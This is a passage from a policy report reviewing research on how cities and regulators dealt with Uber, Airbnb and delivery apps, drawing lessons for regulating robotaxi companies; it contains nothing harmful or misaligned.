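| Trustworthy and powerful | 74% | 5.8 | 3.6 |

Among the students, only the authority that was both trustworthy and powerful collected significantly more than the others. Trust without power added about 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The experiment doesn't establish that trust works only when backed by power. A direct test of whether each strengthened the other's effect on payments was not significant (p = 0.25), and the overall effect of trust narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06).

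Trust without power worked better among the self-employed, raising their intention to pay by about as much as power without trust did. But the self-employed only stated their intentions, while the students lost real money, if only a few euros, by paying more. A robotaxi company on friendly terms with a weak city might similarly make sincere promises, then abandon them when they become expensive.

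Self-employed participants who read about a powerful but untrustworthy authority were the most willing to cheat when detection was unlikely, for example by claiming dinners with friends as business meals. Those who read about a powerful and trustworthy one were the least willing. If companies react the same way, they may comply well in a harsh city they distrust on anything police can see from the kerb, but disclose poorly the faults recorded only in the vehicle's logs.

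Later research broadly supports a role for trust but is less consistent about power. An experiment by Kogler, Batrancea and colleagues (2013), in *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance*, supported the same theory, but the earlier work they review found positive, negative and no effects of power on people's intention to comply. In *Powerful authorities and trusting citizens*, a study of Italy, Kastlunger, Lozza and colleagues (2013) warn that severe fines may backfire. They distinguish power that citizens consider legitimate from power that merely coerces them.

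These experiments are also quite different from a dispute over street permits. The trustworthy version of Varosia held regular referendums and had little corruption, so participants judged a whole system of government rather than one agency. A person who feels a moral duty to pay tax may also behave differently from a company whose lawyers and investors review its decisions.

### How large companies see a regulator

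Parker and Nielsen surveyed companies more like the ones cities deal with. Between mid-2004 and mid-2005, they sent 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses a questionnaire about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national competition regulator, and 999 replied.

In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker used the survey to check whether the enforcement pyramid describes what regulators do. They found little evidence that businesses experienced tit for tat from the regulator. Where businesses did, there was a little evidence of better behaviour but none of better attitudes. A "restorative justice" version of responsive regulation, which relies more on dialogue and repairing harm, was associated with better attitudes but not better behaviour. A city that wants both may therefore need more than one approach, although a survey cannot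 show that the regulator's approach caused either.

In a second analysis, *The Fels Effect* (2011), Parker and Nielsen sorted 898 of the businesses by their opinion of the regulator. The largest group, 415 businesses, saw it as threatening and not very fair, and 312 saw it as unthreatening. Only 171, or 19 per cent, thought it both strong and fair. This last group reported better attitudes to compliance and better systems for managing it, which fits the tax experiments. But Parker and Nielsen thought a company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator. They also relied on what companies said about themselves, and companies with good compliance systems may have thought better of the regulator because they had fewer unpleasant encounters with it.

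More direct evidence on gradual escalation comes from sales tax. *Enhanced enforcement outcomes through a responsive regulation approach to sales tax enforcement* (2017) describes a programme in which officials worked closely with businesses that had evaded the tax and postponed harsher penalties for those that cooperated. As its title indicates, the study reports better enforcement outcomes. It was a natural quasi-experiment, without random assignment. Every business in the programme had already broken the law, so the study cannot show how a regulator should first approach a company with a clean record.

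### Companies that report their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that had reported themselves and committed to self-policing. Those companies later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter scrutiny seems to have been justified.

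This looks cooperative, but it did not work for everyone. In a 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer accidental toxic releases among facilities with clean records, but no such evidence for those with a history of problems. A city might therefore reasonably offer a robotaxi company with a good record fewer inspections in return for its incident reports, and keep inspecting one with a bad record even if it reports just as much.

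The companies chose whether to report, so reporting may not have caused the improvement. Managers who had already decided to clean up may have been more willing to report. Companies also used the policy to disclose paperwork violations more often than serious emissions, as Kaplow and Shavell's theory predicts if they still have much to lose by admitting serious violations. Researchers disagree about whether inspections make companies more likely to disclose violations, so it is unclear how much of this disclosure depends on enforcement.

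### One or two companies instead of hundreds

The Gujarat board regulates about 20,000 plants, while a city may have one or two robotaxi companies. The city already knows which company to watch, so targeting means deciding which streets, software updates or incidents to examine. The city also cannot learn much by treating its companies differently, because any difference in results could come from their cars.

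An independent market for auditors would also be harder to create. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms worked for the plants, so an auditor could lose one client and find another. A robotaxi assessor with two possible clients has more reason to please both, even if a city pays the assessor. Duflo and colleagues suggest that regulators could assign auditors for several years instead of one when auditors need a long time to understand a client. This would suit complex driving software, but it would also give the assessor and the company more time to become friendly.

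It would also be difficult to check the assessor's work. Engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant against a numerical limit, but nobody can repeat a near miss, and fire department records, emergency calls and traffic cameras would seldom reveal one.

The main difference is what the company can do if it dislikes the rules. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off the utilities of about 10 per cent of the plants that later submitted audits. A textile factory with less than $2 million of capital could not easily move, and its owner was unlikely to get the state to abolish the board's powers. Gujarat's industry asked the High Court to throw out the audit requirement and lost. A robotaxi company can send its cars to another city, and in many American states it can ask the legislature to overrule the city it left. None of these studies measured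 whether stricter checks made companies sue, lobby or leave, so a scheme like the one that reduced pollution in Gujarat could provoke preemption in an American state.

Large companies can also turn the evidence on trust to their advantage. Parker and Nielsen warn that big businesses may accuse an effective regulator of unfairness in order to weaken it. Allan Fels, who chaired the Australian regulator until 2003, sought publicity partly to build public support against such lobbying. His critics called this trial by media. A city in a dispute with a robotaxi company must also decide whether to seek publicity, and it cannot assume that a complaint of unfairness is justified.

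## Statistical studies of how cities answered Uber and Airbnb

Uber launched much the same service in well over a hundred American cities within a few years, usually without asking permission, so researchers can compare how different governments responded to one company. Airbnb, where people rent out rooms and homes for short stays, reached many of the same cities at about the same time. Studies of these launches are good at showing which kinds of city resisted, but they are weaker at explaining why because, unlike the Gujarat trials, they have no random assignment.

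### Approvals, bans and inaction in American cities

Tzur (2019), in *Uber Über Regulation*, found that 31 of the 40 largest US cities (77.5 per cent) approved ride-hailing. Regulators rarely enforced the law harshly, even while the companies were operating illegally. Established interest groups made cities somewhat less accepting, but most cities still preferred the newcomers to the taxi businesses they already regulated. Tzur, like Pollman and Barry, attributes this to the companies' success in getting customers to campaign for them.

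Uber fared worse in the larger sample used in *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition* (Paik, Kang and Seamans, 2019). Of the 174 cities in the sample, all of which Uber entered between 2011 and 2015, 62 (36 per cent) banned it shortly after it arrived. *City Power in the Age of Silicon Valley* (Wolf, 2022) found that almost half of large US cities did not regulate Uber at all.

These figures are compatible because the studies counted different things. Paik and colleagues recorded each city's first reaction, and some bans were temporary. A city that ordered Uber to stop in 2013 and licensed it in 2015 could therefore be recorded as banning Uber in their data and as approving it in Tzur's.

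### Mayors who win easily

Taxi companies opposed Uber everywhere, so their opposition alone cannot explain why only some cities banned it. Paik and colleagues argued that a mayor who might lose the next election has to care about riders, who are also voters, while one who wins easily is freer to side with the taxi companies. A long-serving mayor has also had more time to form a relationship with them. The researchers measured political competition by how many terms the mayor had won when Uber arrived, counting more terms as less competition.

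To identify bans, the researchers searched 8,183 news articles, company announcements, and court records. They counted official bans, which cities typically enforced with fines or arrests, and cases where a city nominally allowed ride-hailing but set rules so strict that Uber or Lyft left. Dropping the second group hardly changed the results.

They then used a logit model, which estimates how the probability of a ban varies with several factors. The model covered the 149 cities with complete data and controlled for factors including population, unemployment, crime, tourism, the taxi industry's revenue and the order in which Uber entered them. For an average city, each additional mayoral term raised the probability of a ban by about 4.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.0 to 5.9). In a separate analysis, cities whose mayors had been elected at least three times were 19 points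 more likely to ban Uber than otherwise similar cities. The size of this difference is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for this estimate runs from about 1 to 40 points.

The pattern was stronger in small cities and in those with low unemployment. Under a mayor elected four times, the estimated chance of a ban on Uber was 46 per cent in a small city and 11 per cent in a large one. Paik and colleagues suggest this is because large cities have more journalists and organised groups to publicise an unpopular decision. Under such a mayor, the chance was 45 per cent where unemployment was low and 18 per cent where it was high, perhaps because mayors with many jobless residents welcomed the work Uber offered. The evidence for these differences is weaker than for the main result, since the terms that test them narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053 and 0.051).

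No city held a mayoral election between Uber's arrival and the city's first response, so the dispute over Uber cannot have determined who was mayor. But the number of terms is an indirect measure of competition. Some mayors keep winning because voters like their policies, which may include strict taxi rules. The researchers also assumed that ride-hailing benefits the public and that a ban therefore favours taxi companies. Their data would not distinguish a mayor who banned Uber because of inadequate background checks on drivers from one who banned it to favour taxi companies.

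The study supports the political economy explanation. Cities were more likely to ban Uber if their taxi companies had high average revenue, but after accounting for average revenue, cities with a larger taxi industry overall were less likely to ban it. This fits Olson's argument about small groups with a lot to lose.

### Driver protests and existing rules

Wolf used statistical models to study why some cities acted against Uber and others did not. Responses were firmer in cities where drivers had protested, where taxi regulation was historically stronger and where Uber arrived later. In his summary for Marxist Sociology, he called driver protest and past regulation the strongest predictors. He attributed the effect of protest to a coalition of labour and anti-poverty groups that had already won living wages and paid sick days in many cities. His main example is New York, where drivers' protests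 helped bring about a cap on app-based vehicles.

Protest may not have caused all of this difference, because drivers have more reason to protest where they expect officials to listen. The effect of existing rules could also reflect both the regulator's habits and the political power of taxi owners. A city with detailed taxi rules has more rules for Uber to break and more staff to notice violations, and it may also have more licence holders who stand to lose money.

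Wolf argues that later cities responded more firmly because they had learned more about Uber's harms by the time it arrived. He gives particular weight to a report of assaults by drivers whom Uber had not screened to local standards. If he is right, the firmer response of later cities supports the explanation based on harm.

The data from Paik and colleagues complicate this account. In their sample, cities that Uber entered later were less likely to ban it, although this relationship was not statistically significant after controlling for other factors. The odds of a ban were about four times as high in the first city Uber entered in each state as in other cities. Both studies could be right if later cities regulated Uber more often but banned it less, since by then other governments had shown how to license it. Wolf also studied only large cities, whereas half the cities in Paik and colleagues'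 sample had fewer than about 145,000 residents.

### European cities in 2019 and 2022

*Platforms´ regulatory disruptiveness and local regulatory outcomes in Europe* (Drapalova and Wegrich, 2024) compares 99 cities in 21 countries. It classifies each city's treatment of ride-hailing and of short-term rentals in 2019 and 2022, using official documents, company information and newspapers. The four categories are banning the platform, enforcing existing rules against it, writing new rules and leaving it alone. The table gives the percentage of cities in each category.

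| Response | Uber, 2019 | Uber, 2022 | Airbnb, 2019 | Airbnb, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rules | 49.5 | 15.3 | 55.6 | 43.8 |
| Enforcement of existing rules | 19.2 | 61.2 | 21.2 | 40.6 |
| Ban | 11.1 | 12.2 | 0 | 2.1 |
| No action | 20.2 | 11.2 | 23.2 | 13.5 |

Across Uber and Airbnb, enforcement of existing rules rose from 20.2 to 51.0 per cent of cases. Drapalova and Wegrich conclude that cities gained power over platforms. They treat new rules as a sign that a platform disrupted local regulation, because earlier research found that new rules mostly let platforms operate legally. By that measure, Uber's influence fell sharply in three years.

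Part of the fall may reflect the passage of time. Portugal relaxed its taxi law in 2018 to let Uber operate, and by 2022 that law was no longer new. A city could therefore move from "new rules" to "enforcement of existing rules" without treating Uber any more strictly. The number of cities in the "new rules" category fell from 49 to 15, and it seems unlikely that most of the cities that left it had repealed their rules.

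The 99 cities are also not fully independent of one another. Drapalova and Wegrich found that local rules for Uber mostly matched national ones, except in Spain and Italy. Eighteen of the cities are French, so one change in French law could alter 18 results at once. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that Uber was a transport company, which led several countries and cities that had been lenient to regulate it in the next two years. National governments and the court may therefore have caused some of the apparent growth in cities' resistance.

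Local decisions still mattered in some places. Brno, the second-largest Czech city, banned Uber within days of its launch, while Prague only sent the company's management a formal letter. National law can't explain the contrast, because the country had no national restrictions on Uber, and neither can differences between companies, because both cities were dealing with the same one.

### Whether Airbnb's quieter approach worked

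Drapalova and Wegrich suggest that cities were more accommodating to Airbnb than to Uber because Airbnb kept a low profile and cooperated with policymakers, while Uber openly challenged taxi companies and regulators. If so, a company's conduct can change how a city treats it. But they did not test this explanation, and they give several other reasons for the difference.

The study's own figures give only limited support to the idea that the companies' conduct was the main cause. In 2019, 55 cities had written new rules for Airbnb and 49 had done so for Uber. Including cities that took no action, the totals were 78 and 69. The difference was much larger by 2022, when 57 per cent of cities had either written new rules for Airbnb or left it alone, compared with 27 per cent for Uber. But Uber had replaced Travis Kalanick, the chief executive behind its aggressive strategy, in 2017. If conduct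 were the main cause, the difference should probably have been large in 2019, soon after Uber's most aggressive years. The court ruling and the ageing of new rules explain the timing at least as well as a bad reputation that outlasted Kalanick would.

Differences in existing law are a more convincing explanation. Taxi rules already covered most of what Uber did, so cities could enforce those rules against the company. Housing law dealt with long-term rentals and usually had no specific rules for short ones, so a city that wanted to control Airbnb often had to write new rules, regardless of how the company behaved.

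New rules also do not always favour the company. Barcelona capped how many days owners could rent out their homes and stopped issuing licences in some areas. Lisbon at first welcomed Airbnb, then introduced similar restrictions. Drapalova and Wegrich acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish rules that loosen a platform's conditions from rules that tighten them. Airbnb's higher score may therefore mean that cities had more to restrict.

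The people affected by the two services differ as well. Many Airbnb hosts are middle-class property owners, who may have more influence over local politicians than the migrant workers who often drive for Uber. Uber had obvious, organised opponents in taxi companies and drivers, while the neighbours and tenants affected by Airbnb were more scattered. Airbnb listings also accumulated slowly, so a city might not notice a problem until rents had risen. In a study of the main cities of the 50 largest US metropolitan areas, Peterson (2023) argues that Airbnb activity per resident drives cities' regulation of short-term rentals. That suggests that exposure to the service matters, regardless of how the company behaves.

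Airbnb hosts in the United States also protested publicly against hostile regulations. Their protests coincided with Uber's campaigns closely enough that researchers used the protests to predict where Uber would mobilise its riders.

A fairer test would compare companies that behaved differently in the same industry and city. Interviews by Paik and colleagues suggest comparing Lyft, which often left a city when ordered to, with Uber, which stayed, fought in court and continued to gain customers, partly because it had more money. How those cities later treated the two companies would be much stronger evidence about the effect of conduct than a comparison of taxis with housing.

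### Rider campaigns and state laws

Both companies eventually took their case to state governments. Wen, Walker and Yue (2025), in *By the People and for the People*, studied what happened in the 50 US states between 2012 and 2019 when Uber asked its users to sign petitions for legalisation. They measured when each state passed its first law allowing ride-hailing and how many of four safety rules the state had adopted: higher insurance than the industry had agreed to, fingerprint checks, commercial licences for drivers and yearly third-party vehicle inspections.

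Their first model estimates how a campaign changes the chance that a state that has not yet legalised ride-hailing will do so in a given year. States with campaigns were more than four times as likely to legalise as otherwise similar states. But once ride-hailing was legal, the score for safety rules was more than 75 per cent higher in states where Uber had mobilised its users. With conventional lobbying, by contrast, a one-standard-deviation increase in the companies' share of a state's registered lobbyists was associated with an almost 50 per cent higher chance of legalisation and a 20 per cent lower safety score.

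Wen and colleagues examined why the campaigns might have backfired. The campaigns also affected rules that states passed after legalisation, which counts against the explanation that Uber had accepted stricter rules in exchange for legalisation. The link with stricter rules appeared only where users could edit their messages to lawmakers, which suggests that some riders asked for protections Uber didn't want. The link was also stronger where control of the legislature was closely contested.

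This qualifies Tzur's account of riders as a company's political allies. It also fits the finding about mayors, if political competition makes politicians attentive to riders rather than friendly to Uber. Riders may want the service to be legal but also want drivers to be fingerprinted, so a company that mobilises them can get the law it asked for along with rules it opposed.

Uber may have campaigned where lawmakers were already considering strict rules, so the results do not prove that its campaigns caused either outcome. To reduce this problem, Wen and colleagues used the protests by Airbnb hosts to predict Uber's campaigns. This works only if those protests had no other connection with ride-hailing law. The researchers acknowledge that laws on the two industries may be related, and they make no causal claim.

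States also differed in how heavily they regulated before any campaign began. Deerfield and Elert (2023), in *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, used survival analysis, a method for studying the time until an event, to examine how long states took to legalise ride-hailing after it had started locally, often illegally. States with lighter existing regulation legalised it sooner. Together with Wolf's result, this suggests that a government's earlier approach to regulation predicts its response to a new company. Uber would probably have received some friendly treatment whatever it did.

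### Why legal outcomes are a poor measure of relations

All these studies measure governments' legal responses, but a cooperative relationship can produce the same response as an adversarial one.

| Outcome in the data | How cooperation could produce it | How conflict could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| New rules | The company shares evidence and the city adapts its law | The company launches illegally and campaigns until the city gives in |
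| Enforcement of existing rules | The company agrees to use licensed drivers | Police fine drivers while the company sues |
| Ban | The company stops when asked and negotiates its return | The company keeps operating and appeals |
| No action | Officials and the company settle problems informally | The company breaks the rules and the city cannot respond |

In the study of mayors, Paik and colleagues recorded a single ban if Lyft left after a city announced strict new rules and Uber stayed illegally. That makes sense for their question about mayors, but the ban category loses the difference between a company that complied and one that defied the city.

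A company can also adapt its service to local rules while continuing to challenge them. Valdez (2022), in *The politics of Uber*, calls this "contentious compliance" and describes Uber doing it in New York, Madrid and Berlin. A researcher who recorded only that Uber was operating legally would miss the dispute.

A city's inaction is especially hard to interpret. Drapalova and Wegrich left inaction out of their measure of disruption because they could not tell whether a city lacked the capacity to act or saw no threat. Some U.S. cities also lacked the legal power to act, since most states have overridden local regulation of Uber to some degree. Paik and colleagues ended their study in 2015 partly because state laws had begun to overturn city rules.

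Researchers could add evidence about how the parties talked and behaved. *Stories of the Sharing Economy* (DuPuis, 2018) compared both the narratives about ride-hailing and the regulatory responses across American cities. Narratives can reveal trust or hostility that a list of laws omits, although officials may sound angrier in public than in meetings. News reports and court files could also show whether a company kept operating after a ban, how long it took to answer a request for data, and whether either side voluntarily changed its position.

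### How companies' choices affect the results

Companies choose which cities to enter, so the cities in a study may not represent those outside it. Suppose 100 cities have long-serving mayors and 60 of those cities would ban Uber. If Uber avoids 40 of the 60, researchers would observe 20 bans in the 60 cities it enters, a rate of 33 per cent instead of 60 per cent. They would then underestimate the effect of long-serving mayors on bans.

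This may not have been a serious problem for ride-hailing in the United States. A regional manager at Uber told Paik and colleagues that the company never considered the political strength of taxi companies when choosing cities, because it expected hostility everywhere. Uber started with large markets and made 90 per cent of its launches between the summers of 2013 and 2015, which left little time to pick friendly cities. In Europe, Drapalova and Wegrich coded a ride-hailing response for all 99 cities, but Uber operated in only 66 of them in 2019, so some of the responses were to a service that was not there.

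Cities are also hard to compare because Uber entered them at different times. The cities it entered early were larger on average, had fewer examples to learn from, and were less familiar with the company. A statistical model can account for city size, but it is harder to separate the effect of what officials had learned from the effect of changes in Uber's approach.

Uber's uniform strategy also makes it harder to test the report's other explanations with these data. Uber typically entered cities without asking permission and usually began working with officials only after launch, so there were too few early negotiations to show whether early engagement improves relations. None of the studies measured how much data a company shared with each city. They contain more evidence for the political economy explanation partly because elections, protests and taxi revenues are easier to count than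 private meetings and data transfers.

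## Case histories of ride-hailing and delivery platforms

Case histories follow a single dispute through its meetings, letters, campaigns and court hearings to show how a ban or approval came about, which lists of outcomes leave out. Political scientists often use process tracing, in which they work out what should have happened, and in what order, if each explanation were true, and then look for those events in the record. For example, if a company began to reform before a regulator punished it, the punishment cannot have started the reform.

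### Breaking old rules and getting new ones

In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) studied how Uber was regulated in American cities, state legislatures and courts, and found a pattern they call "disruptive regulation". Uber first disregarded the taxi rules and got away with it, while taxis still had to follow them. Governments then wrote separate rules for Uber, which left two regulatory systems for similar services, whereas ordinary deregulation would have freed taxis from the old rules too.

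They describe the result as "challenger capture" because Uber, the challenger, largely prevailed. In the capture Stigler described, regulation protects established businesses from newcomers. Riders and drivers were numerous but dispersed, so they depended on better-organised "surrogates" to represent them. Uber was one of these surrogates, and it often mobilised large numbers of riders and drivers to lobby for rules it found acceptable.

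Drivers gained less from this than riders did and seldom managed to press their own case, as Collier, Dubal and Carter reported in *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (2017). Most of their protests were small, often with fewer than 30 people. Boycotts tended to fail because the shortage of drivers raised prices on the app, which drew other drivers back to work. Unions took up drivers' grievances but disagreed about what to ask for. Some wanted employee status for drivers, while others accepted contractor status and sought collective bargaining or a drivers' association.

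Uber resisted most regulation, but it fought hardest against employment rights and limits on the number of drivers. Nearly half its drivers quit within a year, so it constantly needed new ones, and even a modest hurdle to signing up could slow its growth. Conflict may therefore depend partly on whether a rule threatens the business model. The same company could cooperate with a city on insurance but fight a cap on vehicles.

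### One company in three countries

In *Regulating Uber*, Thelen (2018) compared Uber's reception in the United States, Germany and Sweden. She interviewed interest groups and coded 631 newspaper articles by the issues and actors they mentioned. Taxi companies raised the issue of competition in all three countries, but the disputes then developed differently.

| | United States | Germany | Sweden |
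|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi market before Uber | Heavily regulated | Heavily regulated | Deregulated in 1990 |
| How opponents or supporters framed the dispute | Innovation and choice against a taxi monopoly | Fair competition against a company that ignored the law | Whether Uber drivers paid their taxes |
| Winning coalition | Uber and its riders | Taxi associations, transport authorities and the main parties | Taxi companies, unions and tax authorities |
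| Result | Most governments adapted their rules to Uber | Courts banned its low-cost service | The low-cost service ended, but Uber stayed with licensed drivers |

In Germany, Uber launched UberPop, its low-cost service with unlicensed drivers, in April 2014. National taxi associations responded so quickly that a court issued a nationwide injunction in September. Uber could not recruit enough drivers, so riders faced long waits and had little reason to campaign for the company. Valdez argues that platforms get their power from mediating between different groups, and in Germany Uber never had enough drivers and riders to do this. The dispute also went to court, where a customer petition would have had little influence.

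In Sweden, riders' payments went through Uber's European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the tax agency had no record of what drivers earned. Drivers had to carry taximeters, but typically set them to the minimum fare of 90 kronor however long the trip was. Uber offered to teach drivers how to file their taxes, but said it was not responsible if they didn't. A government commission then proposed replacing the taximeter with equipment that would send data from the app to the authorities. The proposal supports the view that missing information causes disputes, but Sweden planned to require the information by law rather than wait for Uber to volunteer it.

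Thelen's comparison also limits how widely we can apply the American finding that stricter existing rules predict more resistance to ride-hailing. The United States and Germany both had strict taxi rules but responded to ride-hailing very differently. The strength of existing rules may predict the response only among places with similar political institutions.

Three countries are too few to isolate a cause, and newspapers may emphasise disputes that officials considered minor. The German result was also less final than it appeared, because Uber later expanded there by working with licensed hire-car firms, an example of what Valdez calls contentious compliance.

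### New York's two attempts at a cap

In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of Uber and similar companies while the city studied congestion. Uber added a "De Blasio" option to its app, which showed long waits and let riders send a complaint to the city. The administration dropped the plan that July.

Three years later, the city council halted new licences for most ride-hailing vehicles and told the Taxi and Limousine Commission to set minimum pay for drivers. Seidl (2022), in *The politics of platform capitalism*, used discourse network analysis to explain the difference. This method codes public statements by speaker and position, then links speakers who take the same side to identify coalitions and the arguments that held them together. Seidl concludes that regulation succeeds when its supporters can build a broad coalition, and that a shared narrative helps them do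 so.

In 2015 Uber could present itself in New York as a source of jobs and of rides in neighbourhoods that taxis neglected. By 2018, supporters of regulation could make a case based on congestion and drivers' financial distress that appealed to both taxi and app drivers. The city had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles by then, up from about 63,000 in 2015. According to Thelen, the price of a medallion, the permit to operate a yellow cab, had fallen from about $1.3 million in 2014 to $250,000 two years later. Several drivers had taken their own lives. The Independent Drivers Guild, which had agreed with Uber not to challenge drivers' contractor status, also campaigned for minimum pay.

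The coalition may not have caused the second vote, since groups are more willing to join a campaign they expect to win. Uber's year of scandals in 2017 had also made it a less attractive ally. The coalition is more likely to have caused the vote if groups joined before councillors changed their minds.

The commission's pay rule shows what New York obtained. For each trip, it required at least

(0.631 × miles + 0.287 × minutes) ÷ utilisation rate

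in dollars, where the utilisation rate is the share of drivers' working time spent with a passenger. The initial rate was 58 per cent, so a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes paid $23. At 50 per cent, the same trip would pay about $26.70. The formula therefore gives companies a reason to limit the number of idle drivers.

Lyft and a smaller company, Juno, sued over the pay rule and lost. Uber sued over the cap, which fits the finding that it objects most strongly to limits on the supply of drivers. Uber and Lyft followed the pay rule, but in 2024 they adapted to it by starting to lock some drivers out of their apps when demand was low. This raised utilisation but left those drivers with less work. The commission restricted the lockouts in 2025.

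### London refuses Uber twice

Transport for London (TfL) must license any private hire operator that it finds "fit and proper". It gave Uber a five-year licence in 2012, when the company was still small. By February 2018, about 48,000 drivers had registered to use the app in London.

TfL refused to renew Uber's London licence in September 2017. It said that Uber had misled it about how bookings worked, had software that could be used to evade regulators, and had shown a lack of corporate responsibility on public safety, as Burnett and Supperstone (2019) recount in *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court*. One of the safety complaints was that Uber had failed to report alleged crimes by drivers, according to *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018), a summary by Brick Court Chambers, the chambers of TfL's lawyers.

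Uber at first responded much as it had in New York, accusing TfL of giving in to special interests and gathering almost a million signatures. But it also appealed to a magistrates' court, which had to decide whether the company was fit and proper as of the day of the hearing. Uber could support its case there with evidence of reform, but not with signatures. In its *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2018), the company accepted that the refusal had been justified and said it regretted its public campaign.

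By then Uber had appointed an independent chair to its London board and replaced senior managers. It had also limited drivers' hours, introduced 24-hour telephone support and improved its reporting of crimes, according to ITPro's *Uber granted a 15-month licence to operate in London*. TfL took a neutral position at the hearing, and the court granted a licence for 15 months instead of five years. One condition required independent checks on whether Uber's compliance systems worked.

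Sadiq Khan said that the city had forced Uber to overhaul how it operated (Mayor of London, 2018). The dates partly support him. Uber had promised TfL better governance on 4 August 2017 and had chosen a new global chief executive by September, so TfL's later refusal to license it did not start every change. But TfL had granted Uber only a four-month licence in May and was already asking it difficult questions, so regulatory pressure could have contributed to the August promises.

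Relations worsened again over driver identity fraud. A flaw in Uber's app allowed people to put their own photographs on other drivers' accounts, and 24 people used it to carry passengers on 14,788 trips. When Uber found the first case in 2018, it told TfL that it had dismissed the driver but did not mention fraud. Uber's London board did not learn of the problem until March 2019, and an update to TfL in May wrongly implied that Uber had fixed it. These details come from Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020), which heard Uber's second appeal.

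Taxi drivers alleged a cover-up. The judge found that Uber had mishandled the matter and communicated poorly, but had not tried to hide it. A company can therefore send every notice on time and still leave its regulator uninformed. For the information-sharing explanation, the number of reports matters less than whether they help the regulator understand the risk.

TfL refused another renewal in November 2019. It cited regulatory breaches since the previous appeal and a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Cognizant, which found Uber's methods for changing and releasing software below the expected standard. Uber improved its testing and hired KPMG to assess the changes. TfL then had a third consultancy, PA Consulting, review KPMG's work, and PA Consulting reached the same rating. Plants in Gujarat's old audit system, by contrast, could rely on assessors they had paid, with no independent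 check.

Recorded breaches fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020. London was under pandemic restrictions for much of that second quarter, so fewer trips probably explain part of the fall. Uber had also started its programme to eliminate breaches in February 2019, nine months before the refusal. But the chair of its London board admitted that the Cognizant report had sped up improvements. Although she had reason to seem cooperative in court, her admission gave TfL credit for changes that Uber could have presented as its own.

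In September 2020 the court granted Uber an 18-month licence and ordered it to pay £374,770 of TfL's costs. TfL's licensing director still wanted more time to see whether the new systems would last. In 2022 TfL itself granted Uber a licence for two and a half years.

Of these cases, London's gives the clearest support for the enforcement pyramid. TfL could use short licences, conditions and outside reviews as steps between a warning and a permanent ban. Uber could keep operating during its appeals, so refusal worked more like a deadline than an expulsion. Taxi groups opposed Uber throughout, and one unsuccessfully challenged the 2018 licence in the High Court. Because their opposition was constant, it cannot easily explain why TfL became stricter in 2017 and more lenient later.

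### Agreement on Uber's terms in Washington

In January 2012, Washington, DC's taxi commissioner booked an Uber and had the car impounded. That summer, a council member proposed a minimum fare for Uber at several times the taxi rate, then withdrew the proposal after riders sent tens of thousands of messages. The council legalised Uber's original service later that year and its low-cost service in 2014.

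*Disrupting D.C.* (Wells, Attoh and Cullen, 2023) argues that the city came to accept Uber's account of its problems and how to fix them. Taxis had a record of refusing Black passengers and neglecting some neighbourhoods, public transport was unreliable, and many residents needed work. Uber offered a response to each problem at little cost to the city. The book attributes Uber's success partly to low expectations of government. Officials who doubted that the city could improve taxis or transit itself had less reason to demand much from a company that promised to do it.

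The company and the city agreed partly because the city had stopped asking about matters on which they might disagree, such as drivers' working conditions. This kind of agreement could easily be mistaken for a cooperative relationship. Information sharing would not necessarily reveal the difference, since officials seldom request data about problems they do not consider their responsibility.

Calling the city captured would go too far. Taxi drivers did discriminate, and an official could support Uber for that reason rather than to serve the company. The city also acted against Uber's interest in 2018, when it raised its tax on ride-hailing from 1 to 6 per cent to help fund the Metro.

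### Pay rules from 2024 to 2026

Collier and colleagues considered Uber the easiest gig platform to bring under labour regulation. Governments had not managed even that, so the researchers expected little labour regulation of other platforms. Within a year, New York's pay floor for drivers contradicted their premise about Uber. Rules for delivery couriers contradicted their prediction about other platforms.

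New York City set a minimum of $17.96 an hour for restaurant delivery workers in 2023. DoorDash, Uber and Grubhub sued but failed to block the rule, which took effect that December. Some apps then moved the tipping option to after checkout, and tips fell. The city council responded in 2025 with laws that required apps to offer tipping earlier and extended minimum pay to grocery couriers. Uber and DoorDash sued over the tipping rules, and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, sued over the minimum pay extension.

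Seattle's minimum pay rule for delivery apps, which took effect in January 2024, bases the minimum on the minutes and miles of each job. Companies added fees of about $5 to orders and blamed the law. The council considered cutting the minimum that spring but never did. In *Delivering Higher Pay?* (2025), An, Garin and Kovak found that base pay per delivery rose sharply, but lower tips and fewer deliveries per courier offset the gain, so the most active couriers earned no more per month than before. The companies' warnings were self-interested but not entirely wrong, and a city that treats every such objection as a tactic may miss a real fault in its rule.

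In Minneapolis, Uber and Lyft threatened to leave, as they had in Austin. The city council voted in March 2024 to require them to pay drivers at least $1.40 a mile and 51 cents a minute, and then overrode the mayor's veto. A study for the state, based on the companies' trip records, had found that 89 cents a mile and 49 cents a minute would match the city's minimum wage. In May the legislature set statewide rates of $1.28 a mile and 31 cents a minute and barred cities from setting their own, and the companies stayed.

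For a trip of 10 miles and 20 minutes, the three rates give:

| Rate | Minimum payment |
|---|---|
| City ordinance | $24.20 |
| State study | $18.70 |
| State law | $19.00 |

The final rate for this trip was close to the study's, but the data had not prevented the fight. The study estimated the rate that would match the minimum wage, and many councillors and drivers wanted more. Shared information can settle a disagreement about facts more easily than one about how much a driver should earn.

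The threat to leave was also more useful in Minneapolis than it would have been in New York, one of the companies' most valuable markets. A company that left New York would lose far more business, and a rival that stayed could take it. The companies therefore sued and adapted in New York but threatened to withdraw from Minneapolis, where the state could also override the council.

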